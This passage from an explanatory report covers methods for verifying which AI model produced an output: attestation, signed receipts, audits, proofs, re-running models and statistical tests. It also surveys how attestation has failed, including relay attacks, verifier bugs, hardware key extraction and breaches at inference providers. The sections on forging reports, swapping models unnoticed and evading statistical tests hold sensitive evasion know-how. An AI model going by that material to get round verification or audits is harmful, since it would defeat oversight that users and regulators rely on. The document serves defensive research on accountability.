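| Answering a single question | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 questions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| A multiple-choice benchmark, with data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Quantization | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Fine-tuning, with data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |

Most of the extra time for the single question went on hashing, which took about 27 seconds. Hashing took only about one second longer for the session of 50 questions, because the system hashed the 15 gigabytes of weights once for the whole session. A commercial server could hash its weights once when it loads them. If the weights then stayed in protected memory, the server could spread the hashing time over every answer until the next restart.

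### What companies have built it for

Most existing systems use attestation to keep customers' data private. A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model wants to know that the provider can't read them. Attesting a generic loader that never leaks data meets that need, whichever model it loads.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute. Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp, as *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* describes.

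Outsiders can inspect these systems to very different degrees. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes its servers' software images in a transparency log but releases only part of the source code, so researchers can examine an image but can't rebuild it from source to confirm its origin. The paper found that Google published neither images nor source code. Cohere says its code is open and that anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements. This arrangement is the most useful for identifying a model because an outsider could read the code to see whether it checks the weights and which weights it accepts.

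Attestation can also protect the model from theft, the second purpose of the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The relying party in this case is the model's owner. The weights stay encrypted until a server presents a valid attestation report, and a key management system then releases the decryption key. The paper recommends logging each release. The log could help an investigator establish when a server received the key to a particular model, though the model's owner may control the log and customers would not normally see it. The paper dates from June 2025 and describes a design, not a running service.

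OpenAI moved in this direction during 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across several conversations without letting staff read them, but it did not mention attestation. On November 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product processes data in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". It is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

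Both reports present Private Inference as a privacy feature, and neither mentions identifying the model. OpenAI could add model identification later by including a hash of the weights in the evidence, but it would then have to keep the published values up to date. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, names software updates among the difficulties of such systems. Each update to the measured software changes its measurements, so customers' software that has only the old values will reject a legitimate server.

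### What it costs in speed

Speed no longer seems to be a serious obstacle, at least for small models. *OpenPcc* timed attestation for Llama 3 with eight billion weights on a single H100. It took about two seconds, nearly all of it spent gathering evidence and waiting for the vendors' services. The client's checks took 1.5 milliseconds. A server can reuse a token for five minutes after it is issued. If the server answers 100 requests in that time, the added time averages about 22 milliseconds per request.

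Compared with an unprotected server that had the same network layout, the protected system took 6.7 percent longer to produce the first piece of text in the median test, and generated the rest 3.8 percent more slowly. In the worst case, a single very short prompt, the first text took 29 percent longer. With long prompts and many simultaneous users, the difference was around 1 percent or less.

The main alternative for privacy is to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. *OpenPcc* cites a system of this kind that generates about 0.2 tokens, or word fragments, per second. Its own prototype generated 88 per second for a single user. The figures come from different tests, but the gap is large enough to explain why companies have chosen TEEs.

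These figures don't include the overhead of identifying the model, because the prototype doesn't hash the model's weights for the client. The PAL\*M results suggest that hashing them would mainly lengthen start-up.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a genuine processor, at a stated firmware level, loaded software with particular hashes. If the report contains the server's public key and a response to a fresh challenge, it also shows that the holder of the matching private key was running in that environment at the time. The report identifies the weights only if the measured software checks or hashes them correctly.

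Even then, the report may leave out the operator's standing instructions, filters and settings. If the server receives these as ordinary data after start-up, the measurements need not include them. Two servers with the right weights could therefore produce matching reports but behave quite differently. The measurements are also taken at loading, so they may not change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running software.

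An investigator can check an attestation report months later only if someone has kept the report, the certificates and the reference values. Only the party that chose the random challenge can tell from it that the report is fresh, so anyone else needs a trusted timestamp to date the report. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL\*M so that one party can request the evidence and another, such as a regulator, can check it later. For most services, linking a report to a particular answer requires another record, such as a signed receipt.

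All of this depends on chip manufacturers keeping their signing keys secret and building hardware that measures correctly. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that attackers can extract keys by observing side effects such as timing, and they exclude those attacks and physical tampering from their security claims. Customers may also depend on the verification services that Intel and NVIDIA run. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that privacy also depends on the operators of network relays and the systems that monitor for abuse.

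The software also needs scrutiny, because its developer could write it to hash the advertised weights and then run different ones, and the processor would sign the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting every party audit the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program. If one party controls the only build, the others can't be sure that the program on the server matches the code they read.

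Attestation is more trustworthy when the company that vouches for the hardware doesn't also run the service. Cohere doesn't make the AMD or Intel processors it uses, so it would need a chip maker's help, or a flaw in the chip, to produce a false report. *OpenPcc* says in its text that Google vouches for its own hardware, but its comparison table lists Google's service as having an independent root of trust. The service combines AMD processors with Google's own AI chips, so who vouches for the hardware may differ between the two. Apple designs its chips, runs the authority that certifies them and operates the servers, so it could in principle certify a false report about its own service, and a customer's device would accept it.

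## Linking one output to one model

Providers label the answers of hosted models with a model name. OpenAI has also returned a code called the system fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis found dozens to hundreds of different fingerprints under each model name. They kept their account, location, prompt and settings constant, so the variation came from OpenAI's side. Any part of the serving configuration, including software and hardware, could have caused it, not necessarily the weights.

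The codes do hold some information. The general name gpt-4o and the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, or 94 percent of those the dated version returned. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, in which gpt-4o pointed to that version at the time. But OpenAI alone decides what goes into the field, and it has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

A model name can be correct and still mislead, because the output also depends on how the model is run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely next words, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites Moonshot AI's comparison of companies that host its open-weight model, Kimi K2. On a rough measure of how the model used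 tools, some hosts scored only 61 to 72 percent for similarity to a reference version.

### What a signed receipt contains

An attestation report shows what a server loaded, but not what the server then wrote. A signed receipt adds the missing link. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe receipts for a sandbox in which regulators could test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Software inside the TEE hashes the weights *w* once per run. For each request it then hashes the input *x* and the output *y*, and signs the combination:

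*receipt* = Sign(*H*(*w*, *x*, *y*), *GPU evidence*).

The GPU evidence is the graphics processor's own attestation. The TEE creates the signing key at start-up, never releases it, and puts the matching public key in the attestation report. One report can therefore be used to verify every receipt the server signs until it restarts. In KNOX, the report took about 4 milliseconds and each signature about 0.1 milliseconds. The report, the signatures and KNOX's log of the agent's actions together added less than 1 percent to the running time, excluding the overhead of the TEE itself.

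In an example with invented four-digit hashes, the model's weights hash to 91d4, a prompt to 5b20 and the letter that the model wrote to e8c7. The TEE hashes these three values together, gets 7a13 and signs it. Investigators who later have the letter and the prompt can hash both, take 91d4 from the developer's signed manifest, hash the three values together and compare the result with 7a13. The results won't match if someone has added even a comma to the letter. The investigators also verify the signature with the server's public key, and confirm that the attestation report contains this key and traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

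Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use a slightly different formula in a system that lets several parties query confidential data:

*receipt* = Sign(*H*(*π*, *σ*<sub>in</sub>, *σ*<sub>M</sub>, *output*), *challenge*).

*π* is the operator's standing instructions, *σ*<sub>in</sub> is a signed hash of the input, *σ*<sub>M</sub> is a signed hash of the weights, and the challenge is the verifier's fresh random number. Including *π* closes a gap in attestation reports, which may omit these instructions. An operator who wants to keep the instructions secret can publish only their hash. Neither formula lists settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A receipt covers these settings only if the measured software fixes them or treats them as part of the input.

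The same system shows that one answer can come from more than one model. A second model checks each answer for confidential information. If it finds any, a third model call rewrites the text. In the experiments, models such as Ministral-8B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-8B did the checking and rewriting. A receipt for Ministral's answer would not match a rewritten text, so the system signs each step separately and includes the first receipt in the later ones.

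Agents make this harder, because a single task may involve dozens of model calls and tool calls. KNOX records them in a chain,

*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *seq*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash of step *i* and *seq*<sub>*i*</sub> is its number. Removing, altering or reordering any step changes the last value in the chain, which the hardware signs. If a run stops before that signature, verifiers can treat the record only as an unfinished run.

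None of these receipts shows that the model composed the text. A user could paste in a finished letter and ask the model to repeat it word for word. The receipt would be valid, and only someone who saw the prompt could tell that the letter was copied.

### Tying an audit to the model that answers

Regulators and outside auditors may test one model, only for the public to later get another under the same name. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the test inside a TEE. The auditor uploads an encrypted test and the developer uploads encrypted weights, so neither can see what the other uploaded. The TEE runs the test, signs a record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.

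When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE hashes the weights it receives and stops unless the hash matches that of the audited model. For each prompt, it signs a record that combines the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. A user who gets a dangerous answer could take this record to the regulator and prove that the answer came from a model that had passed the audit.

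The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no protected GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an ordinary GPU produced 202. The paper's introduction puts the system's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. At the paper's prices for 100,000 tokens, $5.80 against $0.12, the protected version costs about 48 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the missing GPU. Signatures added well under 1 percent overhead in the two 2026 systems, which ran on NVIDIA's H100.

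The design has a weaker option for large models, in which the developer can have a TEE quantize the model, submit the smaller copy to the audit and serve the original to users. A signed record links the two files, but it can't show that they behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the 4-bit copy correctly answered 51.4 percent of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while the 16-bit version on the GPU reached 58.9 percent. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Anyone relying on an audit score needs to know which file was tested.

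### Checking a model without trusting the chip

How far a receipt can be trusted depends on how secure the chip maker's keys are and how well the chip resists tampering by the operator who owns it. Several other methods rely less on hardware, or not at all.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Who does the extra work | Can a dishonest provider defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the whole computation | The proof, the prompt, the output and a published commitment to the weights | The provider, at roughly 40 to 50 times the cost of answering in one recent system | Only through a flaw in the proof system or its software |
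| Sampled proof | A commitment to the weights and a few values from inside the computation | The provider, in milliseconds | Possibly, by forging a language model's output |
| Re-running with a known seed | The weights, the full input, the settings and the seed | The verifier, in one pass through the model | Hardly, if the provider didn't choose the seed |
| Statistical test | Many answers from the service and a trusted copy to compare them with | The verifier, in many queries | Yes, by recognizing the test queries |

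Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it, and a proof of the whole computation relies on this. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies a matrix *A* by a matrix *B* and reports the result *C*. A verifier can pick a random vector *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. For matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, this test takes about *n*² steps, while the usual way of multiplying them takes about *n*³.

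Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (2, 3), both sides of the test come to (104, 236). If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, the right side would be (104, 239) and the test would fail. Some choices of *r* would miss the error, but they are very rare if *r* comes from a large enough range.

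A TEE on a server's main processor can use such tests to supervise an ordinary GPU. The chip maker then has to vouch only for the main processor. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind with its own checks for the rounded numbers that GPUs produce. The system answered about a hundred times as fast as zkLLM, an earlier system that relies on cryptographic proofs.

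Cryptographic proofs don't need a TEE. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without necessarily revealing them. The provider then turns every step of the model into equations between whole numbers and proves that these hold at random points. A hash of the proof so far determines the points, so the provider can't choose points that would hide a false equation. Anyone can check the finished proof years later without having the weights.

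Sable (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and a single processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^−103, which is roughly the chance that one attempt at a false proof succeeds. A year earlier, Karvonen and colleagues had dismissed such proofs as impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights.

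To save time, Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime near 2^31. This creates a risk specific to this approach, because a provider could swap one number for another with the same remainder and the equations would still hold. If the prime were 31, for example, 35 could replace 4. Sable prevents this by also proving limits on the size of each number.

The larger drawback is that the proof covers a whole-number version of the model. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, and their results can change with the order of the additions. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3 percent of positions. A whole-number version can still be about as capable as the original. For two newer Qwen models, the MMLU scores stayed within 1.6 points of the original. But a provider has to serve the whole-number version from the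 start, because it can't later produce a Sable proof for a letter that its ordinary servers generated.

Sable is also unsuited to secret weights. Each proof reveals a little about them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, produces such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, in only 18.8 megabytes. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only a single token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point where the reply stops, all of which an investigator with a whole letter would want checked.

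*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove that an individual reply came from a particular closed model, run as companies already serve it, with rounded numbers, random choices and hidden instructions. If this works at full scale, it would remove the need for a special version of the model. So far it is slow, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has also not finished showing that the method used for that proof keeps the weights secret.

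### Checking one random path

A provider could save nearly all of this work by proving only a small, random part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, start from the way a neural network computes. Each unit, or neuron, has a value

*a*<sub>*j*</sub> = *φ*(∑ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>),

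where the *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are the values of the neurons that feed into it, the *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> are the weights on those connections and *φ* is a fixed function. The provider commits to all these values in a hash tree. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks for its value and those of the neurons feeding into it. After checking the formula against the committed weights, the verifier moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

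Checking a complete path always covers the late layers and ends at an input the provider can't change. Checking a single neuron anywhere in the network would be simpler, but it failed in the experiments because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a random check of an early layer would tend to pass.

The provider's part takes milliseconds. In tests with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method never missed a substituted model whose behavior was very different, but this result assumes that the provider honestly reports the substitute's values. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways of forging the values, and all of them failed. They acknowledge, however, that clever tampering with a language model's output could make detection very unlikely, and they leave a defense against this as an open problem.

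Even a weak check can expose a provider that cheats routinely. If each check has a 5 percent chance of catching it, 100 independent checks have about a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100). But a disputed letter is a single output, and checks on other outputs provide little evidence about it. Sampled proofs are therefore better suited to auditing a service than to tracing one text.

### Running the model again

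Investigators who have the weights can test whether the model would have written the text. Repeating the prompt rarely works. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, with all deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. Rounding differences had changed which word the model picked when the options were almost equally likely, and each changed word altered the text that followed.

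Token-DiFR checks an answer token by token without changing it. A language model gives each candidate for the next token a score *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>. Common serving software then adds noise *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the candidate with the highest total, *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *Tg*<sub>*i*</sub>. The noise looks random but is generated from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it.

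Suppose the candidates "yes" and "no" have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the noise values are 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. Adding the noise to the scores gives 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "no". If the text contains "yes", the verifier records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can explain an occasional small gap, but many gaps or large ones suggest a different model or different settings. With an honest provider, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

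For this, the provider only has to record the seed. The verifier makes one pass over the finished text, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Within 300 tokens, less than a one-page letter, the method separated the original model from a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. It needed more text when the honest servers used different types of GPU. In that case, with Llama 3.1 8B and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it needed up to a few thousand tokens to catch every deviation that Karvonen and colleagues tried. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

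A provider has little opportunity to cheat if the customer supplies the seed or the provider commits to it before generating the text. If the provider can name the seed afterwards, it can try many until one happens to fit the text. This is feasible for a one-word answer, but the number of attempts needed grows so fast with length that it is impractical for a text as long as a letter.

The main obstacle is that the verifier needs the weights and the complete input, including the operator's standing instructions, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts can run the check. A match also doesn't identify the server, because anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed could have produced the same text.

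A variant compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values. It can detect a 4-bit copy from two tokens and doesn't require a seed, but it is easier to cheat. A provider could generate the text another way, feed it through the advertised model and record the snapshots, which would match perfectly even though that model hadn't generated the text.

### Comparing answers statistically

A tester can run statistical tests without the provider's help by comparing the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. In one such test, which Karvonen and colleagues summarize, the tester takes one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts, so a cluster of ranks at one end suggests a different model.

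The tester can set the false-alarm rate in advance, but the miss rate depends on the number of prompts and how similar the two models are. Ristea and Mavroudis observed constant changes in OpenAI's serving configuration and report that such changes can cause some existing tests to mistake a new configuration for a new model.

To keep providers from tuning their systems to the test, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend hiding the test's prompts among ordinary-looking requests from different accounts and places. But even a test the provider never notices only describes the service on the days of the test, so it can't show which model wrote a particular letter the month before.

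### What to keep for a later check

A receipt or a full proof is the best evidence of which model produced a particular past output, provided that someone has kept it. A receipt's hash and signature can fit into about 100 bytes, whereas Sable's proofs would take up about 141 megabytes per 4,096-token reply. But a receipt is useless without the records needed to interpret it.

| Record to keep | What goes wrong without it |
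|---|---|
| The exact prompt, standing instructions and output | Nobody can recompute the hashes or see whether the user asked the model to copy a finished text |
| The receipt and the verifier's challenge | Nothing connects the output to a signature |
| The attestation report and GPU evidence | The signature shows only that some key signed the data |
| The manufacturer's certificates, and its lists of withdrawn ones from that time | A verifier can't confirm that the hardware was genuine |
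| The reference values and source code of the measured software | Nobody can tell whether the software hashed the right weights |
| The developer's signed manifest | The hash of the weights doesn't lead to a named model |
| A trusted timestamp | Someone who steals the key later can backdate a forgery |

Some servers put a batch of outputs into a hash tree and sign its root. The user must then also keep the neighboring hashes needed to recompute that root. Re-running the model requires the weights themselves, the seed and the settings.

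Keeping these records conflicts with what many business customers want, which is for the provider to delete their prompts and answers immediately. OpenAI sells this as Zero Data Retention. The design by Schnabl and colleagues goes further by starting every session in a fresh virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage. The prompt, the reply and the receipt then survive only if the user saves them. A customer who wants to complain about an answer can do so, but a user who has forged a government letter will not keep them.

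The provider could compromise by deleting the text and keeping the hashes. Investigators with the exact letter could hash it and search the provider's records for a match. But if the forger had changed a single character after receiving the text, the search would find nothing. Anyone with access to the hashes could also learn about honest users by hashing a guess, such as a common question or a patient's name in a standard form, and checking for a match.

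A provider can block such guessing by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it. If only the user keeps the salt, investigators can't search the records either. If the provider also keeps it, it can still test guesses about its customers. A service therefore has to choose between making its outputs traceable and honoring a strict promise of deletion.

### Receipts in court

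Schnabl and colleagues imagine a self-driving car's operator using their system in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. Two US federal rules of evidence would make such records easier to introduce. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic process or system produces accurate results, so no witness has to appear just to authenticate the records it generates. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, confirms the copy.

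A certificate under Rule 902(14) could establish that the receipt presented in court matches the file on the provider's server. Certification under Rule 902(13) would have to cover the system that created the receipt, including the software that hashed the weights. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification. Both rules settle only whether the record is what a party claims it is, so a judge can still exclude it on other grounds, such as hearsay. The person best qualified to certify how the receipt system works will often be one of the provider's own employees.

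## How attestation has failed in practice

A signed receipt is only as reliable as the attestation report behind it. Since September 2025, researchers have found many ways for a report to pass verification while the server does something the customer did not agree to. Over the same period, attackers have broken into at least two companies that sell attested inference. Most of these cases concern customers' private data, but an operator could use many of the same flaws to hide which model it runs. The flaws differ in how much a valid report still proves. Some reports correctly list the software on the right machine but leave something out, while others describe a different machine or are forged.

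### Correct measurements of part of the machine

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs that use AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) describes several issues that would have left the attestation report valid.

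One weakness came from a configuration file that the server read after taking its measurements. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load extra code that copied every message to another server. Meta now limits the characters that the file's settings may contain and checks for settings that can load code.

Another flaw involved the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. The measurements did not cover these tables, so anyone who controlled the hypervisor (the host software that manages virtual machines) could have used false ones to read protected memory. Meta wrote a start-up program that checks signatures on the tables, and tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

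In both cases, a valid report would still have proved that a genuine processor had loaded the approved software, but it would not have ruled out interference from something the hardware never measured. Such interference can undermine a receipt, because someone who can read protected memory can copy the key that signs receipts and use it to sign a receipt pairing any text with any model. An outsider would have had to break in before using either flaw, but a server's operator normally controls both the configuration files and the hypervisor.

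Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits expects other systems to contain similar flaws, and Google's cloud apparently does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes no signed reference values for the hardware tables in its protected virtual machines, so customers have nothing to compare the tables with. The essay concludes that Google could easily put a backdoor in any of these machines.

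### A genuine report about a different machine

The auditors also found that WhatsApp's attestation reports contained no fresh value from the customer's device. An attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its report and connection keys, then impersonated it indefinitely from anywhere. Meta now includes a random number from each new connection in the report.

However, a fresh random number doesn't stop an attacker from forwarding a new report. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, studied systems that send the report during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens an encrypted connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks, to examine seven ways of tying the report to the connection. All seven, including the random number that Meta added, allowed a relay attack,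 in which the customer's software accepts a report from one machine while talking to another.

The attacker needs the private key that the attested machine created for its connections, but doesn't need physical access. The key could leak through a software bug or be guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signaling success, though Sardar and colleagues don't claim that this has exposed any particular system.

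Sardar and colleagues reported the flaw to the first vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can depend on a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to this method in September 2026. That month, the researchers still considered systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable.

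A vendor can correctly reply that a relay attack leaves the hardware root of trust untouched. The chip's signing key stays secret, and everything in the report is true of some machine. Phala, which sells attested inference and helps develop dstack, an open-source system for it, made a related argument in its *dstack Security Update* (2026). Its engineers classed a similar finding as a design tradeoff. They argued that an attacker would first have to extract a key from inside a protected machine, and that the right response would then be to revoke the machine's measurement.

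This is a reasonable way to assign blame for a break-in, but it doesn't help an investigator identify which machine produced an output. Attesting after the handshake doesn't fully solve the problem either. Investigators check a receipt long after the connection has closed, so anyone with a copy of the receipt-signing key could have made it on any machine. In the KNOX design, the TEE creates a new key at each start-up, so a copied key compromises only the receipts that rely on a single report.

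### Reports that the verifier should have rejected

Anyone checking an Intel attestation report has to confirm that the quoting enclave, the program that signed it, is Intel's. Until January 2026, dcap-qvl, an open-source library for checking these reports, downloaded the data that identifies the genuine program but did not verify the signature on that data. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026), an attacker could have passed off another program as Intel's and signed reports that the library would accept.

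This flaw, CVE-2026-22696, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it over a network, with no account and no access to the hardware. Rahul Saxena of Bluethroat Labs reported it, and version 0.3.9 of the library fixed it. Phala found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

A verdict of "valid" from the old library did not by itself prove that a report was valid. The report may still be good evidence, but an investigator needs the original report, not just the verdict, to check it again with the corrected library.

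The same review found weaknesses that would have produced a false verdict only in some cases. The verifier reported whether a processor's firmware was out of date or revoked, but each application had to decide how to respond. An application that checked only the yes-or-no field "is_valid" could accept a machine with known vulnerabilities. Phala now enforces the firmware check by default and has deprecated the field. Its website also displayed evidence from GPUs without checking NVIDIA's certificates. Phala rated this as low severity and fixed it, but the flaw is more serious for identifying a model, because the GPU performs most of the model's computation.

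WhatsApp's client had a similar flaw because it relied on the security patch level that the firmware reported. An attacker who controlled an old, vulnerable version could have made it report a newer patch level. Meta changed the client to read the patch level from AMD's signed certificate, which compromised firmware can't forge.

Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems disclosed more flaws of this kind in August 2026. Cocos AI's software could accept AMD evidence in which the field that ties a report to a connection was empty. The policies generated by Edgeless's software did not detect every substituted software image, and the advisory was rated critical. The Edgeless flaw is the most relevant of these to model swapping, because an operator that packages its weights in such an image relies on this check to show that it has not replaced them.

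### Forged reports from extracted keys

Developers can fix all of these flaws in software. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that they could also extract signing keys from the hardware, which no software update can prevent. WireTap, disclosed on September 30, affected Intel's older SGX technology on servers with DDR4 memory. Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended the method to servers with DDR5 memory, including those that use Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) connects the problem to the major hardware changes that came with the move from TEEs on personal computers to protected virtual machines on servers.

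The attacker needs physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment. According to the Ritual essay, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the extracted keys came "from fully updated machines in trusted status". The researchers used an extracted key to sign an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and the report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also showed that an attacker with extracted keys can defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without TEE protection.

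A valid report signed with an extracted key shows only that someone once had physical access to a genuine processor. It is not reliable evidence of the software, the weights or the server's location. The key holder can also sign any number of reports, so ten reports from the same processor are hardly better evidence than one.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to memory encryption in current processors, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Changing this requires new hardware, and the paper calls waiting for a robust fix unrealistic as of 2026.

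The manufacturers have not promised a fix. Intel (2025) responded that the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Partly because of this position, TEE.fail has no official vulnerability record or severity score. Sardar and colleagues contrast their own score of 7.5 with the lower or missing scores of hardware attacks, and conclude that attested connections are among the weakest links in the field. But TEE.fail's missing score reflects what the manufacturers have agreed to defend against, so it is a poor guide to how much harm the attack could do.

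For privacy, the manufacturers' position is defensible. A hospital that sends records to a large cloud company mainly needs protection from hackers and curious employees. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centers, which have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. An attacker would have to carry equipment past these defenses, attach it to a live server and avoid leaving traces. The cloud company could order the attack itself, but if anyone revealed it, the company could lose its customers.

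When attestation is used for attribution, the party with the strongest motive to forge a report may own the machine. A government that runs a disinformation campaign from its own servers can take one processor to a laboratory and work on it for as long as it likes, without having to get past guards or worry about losing customers. It needs to extract only one key, which can then sign reports about servers that don't exist.

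The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks the purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and that using it to remove the need to trust the host is a bad idea. An investigator who relies on a suspect's attestation report is using the technology in the way Glaze warns against.

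Governments might not need physical access. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they sell, and that a state with legal power over a manufacturer could demand them. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would still be unwise to treat a valid report as conclusive in a case against the state where the chip maker is based.

### Sound hardware with flawed or bypassed software

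In November 2026, attackers got into attested inference services without breaking the hardware. An experiment by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, revealed the breach at Phala. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web link and fake credentials, and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers for months. None of the three knew until Dragos told them.

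OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, announced on November 22 that it had removed three from its platform. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name them, but it links to an incident report from Phala. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. All of Phala's inference is supposed to run inside TEEs.

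Miller explains that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. A properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. A valid report from a correctly configured Phala machine would have been accurate, but it would have proved nothing about requests sent through the bypass. In principle, a client can simply refuse any server in such a mode. By May, *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that checks providers' attestations daily, had already failed a Phala service on its test for backdoors and debugging routes.

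Phala had suffered another incident on May 31, when an attacker used a flaw in its management interface to add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines. The script may have read those customers' decrypted secrets. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) dates the earliest confirmed activity to about 17 hours before the company patched the interface. Phala advised affected customers to replace the machines and all the secrets on them.

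At NEAR AI, another company that sells attested inference, the flaw was in software inside the TEE. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker ran code on one of its servers through SGLang, the open-source program that serves its models. The attacker needed only network access. According to Miller, NEAR AI had set no password on SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its own proxy exposed one of them to outside requests.

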